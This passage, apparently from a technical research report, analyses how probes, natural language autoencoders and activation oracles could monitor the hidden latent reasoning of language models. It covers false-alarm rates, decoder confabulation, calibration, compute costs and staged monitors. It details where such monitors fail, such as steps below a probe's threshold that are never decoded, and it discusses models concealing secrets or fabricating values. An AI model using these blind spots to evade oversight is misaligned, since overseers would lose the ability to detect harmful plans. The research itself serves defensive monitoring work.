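Even a low chain rate can produce mostly false alarms, because harmful chains are rare. If π is the share of chains that are harmful, R is the recall and F is the false-positive rate for whole chains, the share of flags that are correct is

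precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Suppose 1 query in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. Of a million queries, 100 are harmful and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 10,089 flags are correct, or about 1 in 112.

Better recall barely raises precision. Even if a monitor caught all 100 harmful queries, only 1% of its alarms would be correct. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1% raises precision to 8.3%, and lowering it to 0.01% raises it to 47%. For half of all flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.009% per chain. If errors are independent, that allows one false flag per roughly 67,000 harmless steps for six-step chains, and one per 11 million for thousand-step chains. At this base rate, about one in 1,060 flags from Ramjee's first-step probe would be correct.

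The consequences of these false alarms depend on what an alarm triggers. If it makes the model refuse, nearly 10,000 people in the million-query example are wrongly refused, and people who write fiction or work in security would probably be affected disproportionately. If it sends the chain to a human reviewer who spends five minutes on each, the reviews take about 840 hours, or more than nine hours for each real case.

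Reviewers also get used to false alarms. Someone who checks 50 of these flags a day would find no real case on 64% of days. If boredom led them to dismiss three in ten of the real cases, the system's effective recall would fall from 90% to 63%.

Latent reasoning makes flags even harder to review. When a monitor flags a written chain of thought, the reviewer can read the passage and often dismiss a false alarm in seconds. A flag on a latent step comes with only a score and a vector, so the reviewer would have to use a decoder to find out what caused it, and decoders also make mistakes.

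### Alarms about things the decoder invented

When a second model, the judge, reads the decoder's text, a harmless step can cause a false alarm in two ways. The decoder can invent a danger that the judge then reports faithfully, or the judge can misread an innocent description. If c is the chance that a description contains an invented danger, j the chance that the judge flags such a description, and e the chance that it flags any other, the rate per step is

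a = c·j + (1 − c)·e

With made-up values of c = 0.5%, j = 90% and e = 0.5%, a is about 0.95%. Each kind of error contributes roughly half of that, so a judge that never misread anything would still leave about half of the false alarms.

Bazzani and Mossing measured something close to this. They gave Qwen3-8B 62 clerical tasks that were impossible because some of the information was missing, and kept the episodes in which it reliably made up the missing value without admitting it. Claude Opus 4.8 then scored each description from 0 to 10 on whether it showed that the value was made up. With a threshold of 7, the false-positive rate on honest transcripts was about 1%. If errors were independent, checking every step at this rate would flag 5.9% of harmless six-step chains. A judge told to look for any kind of danger, rather than to answer one narrow question, would have more opportunities to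 make a mistake.

The errors of a decoder and judge also seem to cluster. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked 50 descriptions per transcript for awareness of being tested, and flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts. If each description had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, they would have flagged 39% of the transcripts.

Most confabulations would not set off an alarm. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their Claude Opus 4.6 autoencoder on ordinary documents and had a smaller Claude model split each explanation into claims and check them against the source. Claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about specific details, and most of the false claims had some connection to the source. On a text about Korean historical records, for example, the autoencoder correctly identified the subject but named a chronicle the text never mentioned.

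This is only partly reassuring for a safety monitor, because whether a description is alarming often depends on a detail. "The text concerns a fraud" and "the assistant is planning a fraud" share a theme, and a decoder that reliably identifies the theme but often gets the details wrong could report the second when the text is a harmless story about a swindler. Its false alarms are therefore likely to be most common on subjects close to something dangerous, where probes also do badly.

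Lek and colleagues independently tested the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open text models. Their judge compared every claim with the source text and marked it as supported, contradicted or unsupported.

| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the explanation's tokens in such claims | Accuracy on classification questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 79.4% |
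| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 84.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 85.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 82.7% |

The last column shows how often another model, given only the explanation, could answer questions about the source, such as its topic or tense. The explanations evidently contain useful information even though most of their individual claims fail the check.

The second column gives the rate of unsupported claims, which are those the source neither states nor implies. These aren't necessarily false, since they would include a correct report that the model privately suspected a test. Such reports are the main reason to use a decoder on a safety problem, but comparing claims with the source can't distinguish these reports from inventions. Researchers can measure confabulation only in claims about the text, and they have no direct way to know whether claims about hidden reasoning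 are more or less reliable.

Further training doesn't seem to solve the problem, since confabulation stayed roughly flat in the Claude autoencoders and grew in the open ones. Lek and colleagues also cite an experiment in which autoencoders trained from different starting points rebuilt activations about equally well, but some gave much less plausible explanations than others. Bazzani and Mossing found that scores on all their tests improved during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing the historical period of a text or how the model had solved a maths problem.

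### Can anything filter out the false claims?

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether the error in reconstructing an activation from its explanation can reveal a false claim. Falsifying one claim in each explanation made almost no difference. The right activation out of 40 was identified in 95.0% of cases with the original explanations and 94.9% with the falsified ones, against 2.5% by chance. Changing one claim increased the angular reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees, whereas substituting the explanation of a different activation increased it by 23.86 degrees.

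The effect is so small because the reconstruction is already some distance from the true activation, and the false claim moves it almost at right angles to that error. If the error is 30 units long and the edit moves the reconstruction 2 units sideways, the new error is √(30² + 2²), or about 30.07. Measuring reconstruction error can therefore show that a description belongs to a different vector, but it does almost nothing to catch one alarming false claim in an otherwise suitable description.

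Fraser-Taliente and colleagues decoded the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the explanations for earlier tokens repeated each claim about the final token. Repeated claims were more likely to be true, so the researchers give more weight to a specific claim when it appears at several tokens.

Another approach is to train the decoder to make fewer false claims. Bazzani and Mossing trained their autoencoders for 50 more rounds with an added reward, which a judge model raised for claims it could verify against the text or its likely continuations and lowered for false ones. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, but the decoder became somewhat less likely to mention a concept the researchers had injected into the activations.

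Applying the same kind of pressure throughout training made the descriptions vague. One source text announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary autoencoder wrongly placed it at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the heavily supervised one described an "academic event" in a "likely university setting". The vaguer description is hard to fault but not very useful. The judge neither rewarded nor penalized claims about the model's inner state, because it could not check them. The method may therefore improve claims about the source text without making claims about deception more reliable.

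### How far to trust an oracle's answer

Activation oracles also produce false explanations, and the question asked can make them more convincing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one why a model had responded as it did to a request about bypassing electronic locks. Its output was a false and unrelated explanation about how memorable a brand name was. The researchers find these errors harder to spot than an autoencoder's.

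One remedy is to ask the oracle several times. In the secret-word game, Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers per item and kept the result only if at least eight agreed. A single answer was right 46.6% of the time. The filter kept 19.4% of items, and 94.3% of those were right. Per 1,000 items, it cuts wrong answers from 534 to about 11, but it also cuts right answers from 466 to about 183.

Requiring samples to agree removes random errors far better than systematic ones. If an oracle falsely reports a particular danger in 10% of its samples, independently each time, the claim will appear in at least eight of ten samples, and so pass the filter, about once in 2.7 million attempts. If something in the question or the vector raises that rate to 90%, the false claim passes in 93% of cases. The filter will therefore miss most false alarms from an oracle that consistently mistakes fiction for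 deceit.

A filter also requires a measure of confidence. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared five such measures on oracles for four text models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had learned to hide one of 20 words, and they tested each measure on 6,000 attempts per oracle. AUROC here measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, not harmful chains from harmless ones.

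| Source of the confidence score | Accuracy across the four oracles | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring each of the 20 possible words | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 22–43% | 0.67–0.91 |
| Scoring five fixed labels, from "very low" to "very high" | 22–43% | 0.64–0.81 |
| Asking the oracle to write a number from 0 to 100 | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 |

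The written confidence score is useless, since one oracle gave 100 on almost every attempt, whether or not it was right. Scoring a list of possible words works best because it leaves out generic answers, such as "secret" or "password", that would otherwise compete with the correct one. This method found the hidden word in 23% to 30% of the cases where none of the 20 sampled answers named it, so a lack of agreement among sampled answers doesn't show that the vector contains nothing.

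The best method needs a list of possible answers, so somebody has to name the dangers in advance. An oracle used this way loses much of its advantage over a probe. For an auditor who doesn't know what to look for, Torrielli and colleagues recommend using agreement or token probability to decide which answers to check first.

Scoring "Yes" against "No" has the same limitation, but the margin between them is a continuous score, so a developer can set a threshold on harmless chains, as with a probe. The alarm is still weak. In the flattery test, the oracle kept answering "No", but Bauer and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.83 by using the margin. If the scores for both groups followed bell curves of equal width, that would correspond to about 16% recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

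Confidence scores also depend on how common harmful chains are in the data used to calibrate them. An oracle is calibrated if the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Suppose an oracle is calibrated on a test set in which half of the chains are harmful, and it gives a chain a 90% probability of harm, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 1 in 10,000 chains is harmful in real use, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 9,999, or a 0.09% probability of harm. The secret-word experiments are an extreme case, since every model in them had a secret to find.

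### What still works with six latent steps

Of these remedies, resampling transfers best to latent reasoning because it needs only one vector. A monitor could decode each of the six latent steps ten times and compare the answers. Scoring a fixed list of answers, or "Yes" against "No", also works on a single step. Choosing the threshold on whole harmless chains works too, and errors accumulate little over only six readings. None of the decoder experiments behind these remedies used a latent-reasoning model, so the remedies' accuracy on latent steps is unknown.

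Checking whether claims repeat across positions is much less promising. Six steps offer fewer comparisons than the ten tokens in the Claude experiment, and a correct claim may not recur. On Carmen's problem, 30 was the top token at the second latent step and 40 at the fifth. A rule that kept only claims found in most steps would probably reject both as confabulated. It might also accept a false claim the decoder inferred from the question, since all six steps depend on it. Repetition could still help with a plan that persists through the whole chain, as long as the monitor doesn't treat a single appearance as evidence of confabulation.

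Short chains also limit how much an oracle can read. Bauer and colleagues found that hallucinations fell roughly in proportion to the number of positions they supplied, and they recommend at least 20 when comparing an oracle with a text-only monitor. The oracles that Torrielli and colleagues tested read ten. Six latent steps provide fewer positions than either. A developer could add activations from several layers of each step, for example using five layers to get 30 vectors, but vectors from the same step overlap heavily and would provide less information than 30 separate positions.

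Supplying more vectors can also increase copying. When Bazzani and Mossing gave an autoencoder 12 consecutive positions instead of one, the longest passage it quoted from the source averaged 11.2 tokens, up from 2.8. They saw no serious harm to their test results. Copying is a bigger risk with a latent chain, because a decoder could recover the question and solve it again.

The original text is the last check available on a decoder's output, and latent reasoning leaves less of it. Readers can reject a claim that Carmen is solving chess problems by comparing it with the question, but the question can't show whether the model intends to misstate the total. If the model then correctly answers 70, the plan may never have existed, or the model may have dropped it.

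## What does checking every latent step cost, and does staging the two methods help?

Checking every latent step with a linear probe takes almost no compute, while describing every step with a natural language autoencoder takes hundreds of times as much compute as the reasoning itself. In a staged monitor, a probe checks every step and passes only the suspicious ones to the autoencoder. On models that reason in text, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have measured large compute savings from staging. But the autoencoder describes only the steps the probe flags, so it loses most of its ability to find dangers that nobody anticipated.

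### Counting operations

A model with N parameters performs about 2N arithmetic operations per latent step, since it uses each parameter for roughly one multiplication and one addition. This count excludes attention to earlier positions, which adds little when the context is short. A linear probe performs about 2d operations, where d is the number of entries in an activation. The logit lens, which scores each of the V tokens in the vocabulary, performs about 2dV. A decoder that is a language model as large as the target performs another 2N operations for every token it reads or writes.

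Suppose a version of Gemma 3 27B reasoned in latent steps. The existing model's configuration file on Hugging Face lists a width of 5,376 and 62 layers, and another copy there lists a vocabulary of 262,208 tokens.

| Work done for one latent step | Arithmetic operations | Compared with the step |
|---|---|---|
| Computing the step | 54 billion | 1 |
| Linear probe on one layer | 10,752 | about 1/5,000,000 |
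| Linear probe on all 62 layers | 667,000 | about 1/81,000 |
| Logit lens | 2.8 billion | about 1/19 |
| Activation oracle, 20-token prompt and 10-token answer | 1.6 trillion | 30 times |
| Autoencoder description of 130 tokens | 7 trillion | 130 times |
| Autoencoder description of 500 tokens | 27 trillion | 500 times |

The table has two rows for autoencoders because reported description lengths differ. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give a length of about 500 tokens, but *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that the verbalizers they released for open models, including Gemma 3 27B, produce 130 tokens on average. Neither row includes the judge that reads the description, and a judge as large as the target would roughly double the total.

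A hundred single-layer probes would add about 0.002% to the compute for a step. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar estimate for an all-layer probe on Gemma 3 27B. It uses smaller model dimensions than the published ones, but the probe's added compute is effectively zero either way.

The logit lens is the only form of translation that takes little enough compute to run on every step. It multiplies by the output matrix, as an ordinary model already does each time it writes a token. Coconut skips this multiplication during latent reasoning, so running the lens only adds it back. Someone or something still has to read the resulting lists of tokens. If a 27-billion-parameter judge read the top ten tokens from each step, it would use ten times as much compute as the reasoning. Searching the lists for alarming words would take almost no compute,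 but somebody would have to choose the words in advance, much as they would have to choose what a probe detects.

An oracle uses less compute per latent step if it reads a whole chain at once. With six placeholders instead of one, the prompt would have about 25 tokens, so a 10-token answer would take as much compute as 35 latent steps, or about six for each step it covers. Sampling ten answers to see whether they agree would raise the total from 35 to about 125.

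### Translating everything

An autoencoder would write about 3,000 tokens to describe all six latent steps of a Coconut chain, or 780 with shorter descriptions. On grade-school maths, the written reasoning that those steps replaced took fewer than 30 tokens. A developer who wanted something readable for every query could let the model write out its reasoning, using about a hundredth as many tokens as the full-length descriptions. Both written reasoning and descriptions can leave things out. Translating everything therefore makes sense only if latent reasoning achieves something that written reasoning can't, or if there are few chains to translate.

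The ratio is lower if we count the whole query. With a 50-token question and a two-token answer, the model processes 58 tokens and latent steps in all, and the 3,000 tokens of description are about 52 times that number. Longer latent chains bring the ratio closer to 500.

Looped models take even more tokens to check. Huginn passes through 6,400 states in a 200-token answer, so describing each state in 500 tokens would take 3.2 million tokens. Describing only the last state before each token would still take 100,000.

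Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it infeasible to describe every token during a production model's reinforcement learning, and impractical to cover more than about ten thousand tokens of a single transcript. Ten thousand descriptions would be enough for about 1,700 six-step chains, so researchers could translate all 7,164 latent steps for the 1,194 arithmetic problems that Dilgren and Wiegreffe used. A service that answered a million such queries a day would have to generate three billion tokens of description daily.

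### Delay

A monitor can stop a harmful answer only if it finishes before the answer goes out. A probe can score a step as soon as the model has computed it, so all six scores for a Coconut chain are ready before the model writes its first answer token. A decoder writes its description one token at a time. If both models run at 50 tokens per second (an illustrative speed), the latent chain takes 0.12 seconds and a 500-token description of one step takes 10 seconds. Describing all six steps in parallel still takes 10 seconds.

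A developer could send the answer immediately and translate the chain afterwards. That would help an investigator work out what went wrong, but it would be too late to prevent the problem. An oracle that only outputs "Yes" or "No" would be much faster, because it can process its prompt in a single pass.

### The cost of training and labels

Training an autoencoder is mostly a one-time task. For Gemma 3 27B, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed 1.5 days of reinforcement learning on two machines with eight H100 GPUs each, or 576 GPU-hours, to raise the fraction of variance explained from 0.38 to 0.71. This excludes the supervised stage that comes first, and the resulting autoencoder reads only one layer. A developer who didn't know which layer held the dangerous content might have to train several autoencoders.

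Updated versions of a model may not need new autoencoders. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, the secret word appeared in 14% to 27% of the descriptions that unchanged verbalizers produced from the Taboo models' activations. But converting a text model to latent reasoning may change its activations much more than training it to conceal a word, and it is unknown whether a verbalizer would still work afterwards.

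Training a probe takes so little compute that Kramár and colleagues trained 100 copies of each design from different random starting points and kept the best. Finding good training examples takes more effort. For *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's response could do significant harm, such as requests for medical advice. They used GPT-4o to write and label the training examples. Adding just 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved it significantly, and with more it outperformed a prompted 70-billion-parameter language model.

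Labels for latent steps are harder to get. GPT-4o can read a message and judge what is at stake, but it can't read a latent step. The label has to come from the prompt, the model's later behaviour or the way researchers trained the model, and these usually describe a whole chain rather than one step. Cunningham and colleagues had a similar problem with text, because each of their labels covered a whole exchange between a user and a model, while the probe had to score every token. They gave most weight in training to the positions where the probe was most confident of harm:

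w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ_s exp(z_s/τ)

Here z_t is the probe's score at position t, averaged over the last 16 tokens, and τ, which is set to 1, controls how concentrated the weights are. Suppose a probe scores the first step of a six-step harmful chain 4 and the other five steps −2 each. The first step receives 98.8% of the weight, so the loss is 0.04. With equal weights, the loss would be 1.78, and training would raise the probe's scores on five steps that may contain no harm.

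The 16-token average would not suit a chain of six steps. When a training sequence has fewer than 16 tokens, Cunningham and colleagues average all of them, but averaging all six steps worked badly on Ramjee's model. A latent version would probably have to score each step separately.

Developers also have to retrain a probe when the model's activations change. They can reuse labels based on the prompt, but have to collect new labels for the model's behaviour. Storage is not a problem. At two bytes per number, six activations from one layer of Gemma 3 27B take up about 65 kilobytes, while those from a million-token prompt take up about 11 gigabytes. Data on that scale didn't fit in the memory of Google's accelerators, so training on long prompts cost Kramár and colleagues 22 times as much.

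### How staging saves compute

If a first stage costs c₁ per case and passes a share f of cases to a second stage that costs c₂, the average cost per case is

c₁ + f·c₂

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic reduced both terms. Their classifiers look for harmful content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an earlier version, both stages were language models. The first used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the average compute was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of that needed to run the second stage on everything. The first stage accounted for about 77% of this average.

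Their production system uses a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations as its first stage. The probe is nearly free and passes on about 5.5% of traffic, so the average cost is about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the earlier figure. When the probe's score crosses a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

z = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

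The researchers tested the system on a month of real traffic in a shadow deployment, which normally means scoring queries without acting on the scores. They also paid people to look for serious weaknesses in each version.

| System | Compute relative to the oldest | Real queries refused | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
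| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Two language-model stages | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then language model | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The last system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single classifier in the second row. A newer classifier with a more efficient setup accounts for about a threefold reduction, so not all of the savings come from staging. The figures in the last column are less certain than they look because testers found only 1 to 13 serious weaknesses in each system.

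The savings didn't require a loss of accuracy. In a separate test on about 7,000 exchanges, combining the probe with the classifier worked better than either alone. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this is because the two methods make different mistakes. The probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than the scores of two language-model classifiers were with each other.

McKenzie and colleagues saved less because they sent more cases to a language model. They ranked test cases by a probe's score, had the language model score those nearest the median, and averaged the two scores. This typically matched the language model's performance with a half to a third of the compute. For instance, a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B did as well reading 40% of the cases as reading all of them. On its own, their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-positive rate, against 55%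 for the best language model. It caught substantially more at false-positive rates of 20% to 40%, which are acceptable in a first stage if the second takes little compute.

Their routing rule would not work well on real traffic, though. Half of their test cases were high-stakes, so the cases near the median were the uncertain ones. If one chain in 10,000 is harmful, the chains near the median are ordinary harmless ones, and sending the middle 10% to a decoder would decode only those and never the highest-scoring chains.

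Kramár and colleagues avoid this problem by using two thresholds. Prompts that score below the lower one pass, those above the upper one trigger an alarm, and Gemini classifies those in between. One version of this monitor had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide. Sending more prompts to Gemini reduced the combined error up to a point, then increased it.

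### The budget for latent steps

The second stage in these systems uses much less compute than a decoder because its classifier reads existing text, while an autoencoder has to write hundreds of tokens about each step before a judge can read them. Sending a share f of latent steps to an autoencoder that writes 500 tokens per step adds 500·f times the compute that the model used for its latent steps.

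| Share of latent steps described | Added compute, 500 tokens each | Added compute, 130 tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5%, the share Anthropic's probe passed on | 27.5 times | 7.2 times |
| 1% | 5 times | 1.3 times |
| 0.1% | 50% | 13% |
| 0.01% | 5% | 1.3% |

A probe that passed on as much as Anthropic's would therefore send far too much to the decoder. Even if it passed on only 0.1%, the decoder would add half as much compute as the model uses on latent steps, or about 5% of what the model uses on the whole 58-token query.

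These figures assume that the decoder describes only the flagged step, but a reviewer would probably want to see the whole chain. If the probe flags 0.1% of steps and its errors are independent, it flags about 0.6% of six-step chains. Describing all six steps of each flagged chain would add three times the compute used for the latent reasoning, rather than half of it.

The best available probe for harmful latent reasoning falls far short of these rates. Ramjee's first-step probe flagged 9.4% of harmless chains. Describing just the first step of each flagged harmless chain would take as much compute as an average of 47 latent steps per chain, almost eight times as much as the chain itself. A stricter threshold would reduce the compute needed, but the probe would miss more harmful chains.

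It is also unclear how many false alarms a decoder would remove. Suppose a probe flags 1% of harmless steps, and a decoder and judge together also flag 1%. If their errors are independent, only 0.01% of harmless steps will trigger both. If the decoder and judge repeat half of the probe's mistakes, 0.5% will, which is fifty times as many. Anthropic's probe read activations while its classifier read text. A decoder reads the same vector as the probe, so a feature that misleads one, such as a fictional setting, might well mislead the other.

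Reconstruction error also cannot show whether a flagged step is dangerous, because *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* found that this error barely changes when one claim in a description is false.

### What the decoder never reads

A latent step that scores below the probe's threshold never reaches the decoder. If the probe catches 90% of harmful chains, and the decoder and judge confirm 80% of those, the staged monitor catches 72%. A perfect decoder could raise this to at most 90%.

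For dangers without a probe, the share could be close to zero. A deception probe would probably have given low scores to the activations that helped explain Claude Opus 4.6's switches into Russian, so a staged monitor would never have decoded them. With staging, the decoder can still explain an alarm but loses most of its ability to discover something new.

A broader first stage would help somewhat. McKenzie and colleagues' probe looks for situations where harm of any kind is possible. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI has similarly used a first stage for biological risks that only checks whether the content is about biology. A latent monitor could send every chain about passwords, money or the model's own training to the second stage. But broad topics include a lot of harmless traffic. If 2% of chains involved one of these topics, describing all of their steps would take ten times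 as much compute as the latent reasoning in all chains combined.

### Describing a random sample

Another option is to ignore the probe's scores and describe some steps at random. Describing 0.01% of steps adds 5% to the cost of latent reasoning and covers about 0.06% of six-step chains. This is no use for stopping a particular harmful chain, but it can reveal a problem that recurs. If a share q of chains has the problem, and a description from such a chain reveals it with probability r, the chance of finding it at least once in n sampled chains is

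1 − (1 − q·r)^n

If r is 50%, about 600 descriptions, or 300,000 generated tokens, give a 95% chance of finding a problem that occurs in 1% of chains. For a problem that occurs in one chain in 10,000, reaching the same chance takes about 60,000 descriptions and 30 million tokens. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless descriptions, about the rate Bazzani and Mossing measured on a narrow question, those 60,000 descriptions will produce roughly 600 false leads and about three real ones.

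*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* contains the closest test of sampling, though it uses models that work in text. The researchers described every token in a large set of transcripts, and a judge marked each description that mentioned the threat an auditor would be looking for. They then measured how often an auditor who read only 5% of the descriptions would find at least one marked description, relative to an auditor who read them all.

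| Dataset | 5% chosen at random | 5% chosen by chat structure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenPromptInjection (instructions planted in a prompt) | 76.1% | 99.5% |
| Taboo models (a concealed word) | 59.4% | 95.8% |
| Tensor Trust (a model guarding an access code) | 100% | 100% |

Chat structure here means a token's position and whether it belongs to the user's message, the model's reply or the formatting between them. A simple classifier trained on these features usually chose better positions than selection based on signals from the model's computation, such as uncertainty about the next token. On a fourth dataset, which contains lies, the classifier achieved 81.3%, apparently because the evidence was spread across the whole conversation.

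Random sampling did fairly well, but the test was lenient. The transcripts contained known threats, and the judge checked whether a description mentioned the threat, not whether the description was true. Describing 5% of tokens, with 130 tokens per description, still takes 6.5 times as much compute as running the model on those transcripts, which is practical in an audit but not for every user.

A latent chain has no chat structure to help choose which step to describe, but the step number might serve instead. Ramjee's probe worked best at the first step, while on Carmen's problem the logit lens found the first two results at the second and fifth steps. Describing one well-chosen step would take 500 tokens per chain instead of 3,000. However, the best step may depend on the danger, and a developer looking for an unknown danger would not know which step to choose. Varying the step at random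 would be safer until enough descriptions showed where useful content tended to appear.

### Turning a discovery into a probe

A developer could also use a decoder to find out which probes to build. The decoder would describe a sample of chains offline, where delay doesn't matter. If an unexpected theme kept appearing, researchers would check it by another method, collect examples with and without it, and train a probe. Decoding the sample might take 300,000 tokens once, and the new probe would then check every later step using a five-millionth of the compute needed to produce that step.

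This addresses a problem McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge: someone has to decide in advance what probes should look for. Parts of the process have worked on text models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used written descriptions to find the faulty training data behind the language switching, and Yoo and Skapars used descriptions to choose directions that made a deception probe transfer better. Neither group discovered a new danger with a decoder and then monitored for it with a probe.

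Labels are the weak point here too. Using the decoder's descriptions as labels would be quick, but the probe could learn the decoder's mistakes. If the decoder often described stories about swindlers as plans to deceive, the probe would learn to flag those stories, and its agreement with the decoder would look like confirmation. Labels based on the model's later behaviour would be better evidence when that behaviour is visible.

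Fraser-Taliente and colleagues propose a way to build probes without collecting examples. The reconstructor already turns text into activations, so it could be trained to produce a probe from a written description. A simple version would reconstruct one activation from "the assistant plans to mislead the user" and another from "the assistant plans to answer honestly", then use the difference as the probe's weights. They have used such differences to change a model's behaviour but not to detect anything, and Donnelly and colleagues' results show that a direction can work for one purpose and fail for the other.

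None of these replies to the limits of staging has been tested on latent reasoning. Experiments on Coconut and CODI have applied probes and the logit lens to latent steps, but they have not used a staged monitor, sampled descriptions, or built a probe from a decoder's findings. A reasonable first test would use a model with two planted flaws. Researchers would give the monitoring team a probe for one flaw and count how many random descriptions the team needed to find the other and build a probe for it. Ramjee's GPT-2 model is probably too small for this, because an autoencoder's verbalizer starts as a copy of the target and GPT-2 would struggle to write useful descriptions. The test would need a larger latent reasoner, or a decoder built from a more capable model.
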